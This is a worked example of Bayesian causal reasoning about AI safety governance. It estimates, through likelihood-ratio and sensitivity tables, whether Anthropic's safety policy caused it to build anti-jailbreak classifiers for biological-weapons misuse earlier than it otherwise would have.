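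The claim for this worked example is that Anthropic's policy gave the company clearly stronger defences against biological-weapons jailbreaks by May 22, 2025 than it would have had without a policy. The claim covers policy versions up to 2.2, so the result would not apply to the looser version 3.0.

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic's leaders were worried enough about catastrophic misuse that they would have built equally good defences by the same date without the safety policy. The commercial and legal explanations for these classifiers are much weaker.

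An investigator could decide in advance that three findings would count against the claim: that Anthropic had finished the classifiers before it adopted the policy, that the people who built them gave some other reason for doing so, or that the company made similar efforts where the policy didn't call for them. Anthropic was still building the classifiers a year after it adopted the policy, and none of the builders seems to have given a detailed public account. But the company has made large efforts outside the policy, so these go into the table as evidence against the claim.

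There is little doubt about existence and specificity, because outside testers found the classifiers hard to break and the classifiers block material on a danger that the policy names. The ratios below therefore concern only cause, and they are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| Group of traces | Probability if the policy made the difference | Probability if leaders would have done it anyway | Ratio |
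|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: the October 2024 plan, the ASL-3 bounty, and stricter protections for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost: a higher computing bill and blocked customers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Insiders: Karnofsky's post and Anthropic's announcement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Efforts outside the policy: the hacking classifiers and the November 2026 delay | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
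| Other developers: strong safeguards at OpenAI and weak ones at Google and xAI, though all have frameworks | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The planning traces fit the policy closely, but the policy might include work that worried leaders already intended to do, which lowers the ratio. Such leaders would also have accepted the cost. The insiders' ratio is the same as for Karnofsky's account alone, because the announcement adds almost nothing.

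The efforts outside the policy suggest that Anthropic's leaders act on their worries without a written requirement. The ratio is 0.6 rather than lower because these efforts came a year or more later, when the models were far more capable, and because the first classifiers had given the company skills it could reuse. FAR.AI's results count slightly against the claim because they show that a framework alone doesn't produce strong safeguards. But Karnofsky would expect a policy to achieve little at a company whose staff don't take it seriously.

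The five ratios multiply to about 2.5, which raises even odds to a probability of 72%. The result would have been 93% if an investigator had counted the three planning traces separately at 1.5 each and the two insider statements separately at 2.5 each, instead of grouping each set.

The two least certain ratios are those for the insiders and for the efforts outside the policy. The insiders' ratio depends mostly on how far to trust one man with a large stake in the answer, and could reasonably be from 1.2 to 4. The ratio for efforts outside the policy depends on how much we can infer from Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 about what it would have done in 2025, and could be from 0.3 to 0.9. This table shows the probability of the claim for each combination of these ratios, starting from even odds.

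| Ratio for insiders | Outside efforts at 0.3 | Outside efforts at 0.6 | Outside efforts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| 2.5 | 56% | 72% | 79% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 86% |

The policy therefore probably made a real difference to the jailbreak defences, with a best estimate of about 70% and a range from just under 40% to about 85%. Someone who distrusts Karnofsky and thinks the 2026 efforts reveal a lot about the leaders could reasonably believe that the claim is more likely false than true. The estimate also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand would end at 39% using the middle ratios, and between 13% and 60% using the others.

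The next evidence to look for is a detailed first-hand account, because another hundred job postings would barely change the estimate. Suppose a researcher who built the classifiers reported in detail, independently of Karnofsky, that managers had moved people onto the work because of ASL-3. If that account had a ratio of 4, it would raise the estimate from 72% to 91%. An equally credible account that the team would have done the same work without the policy, with a ratio of 0.25, would instead lower it to 39%.
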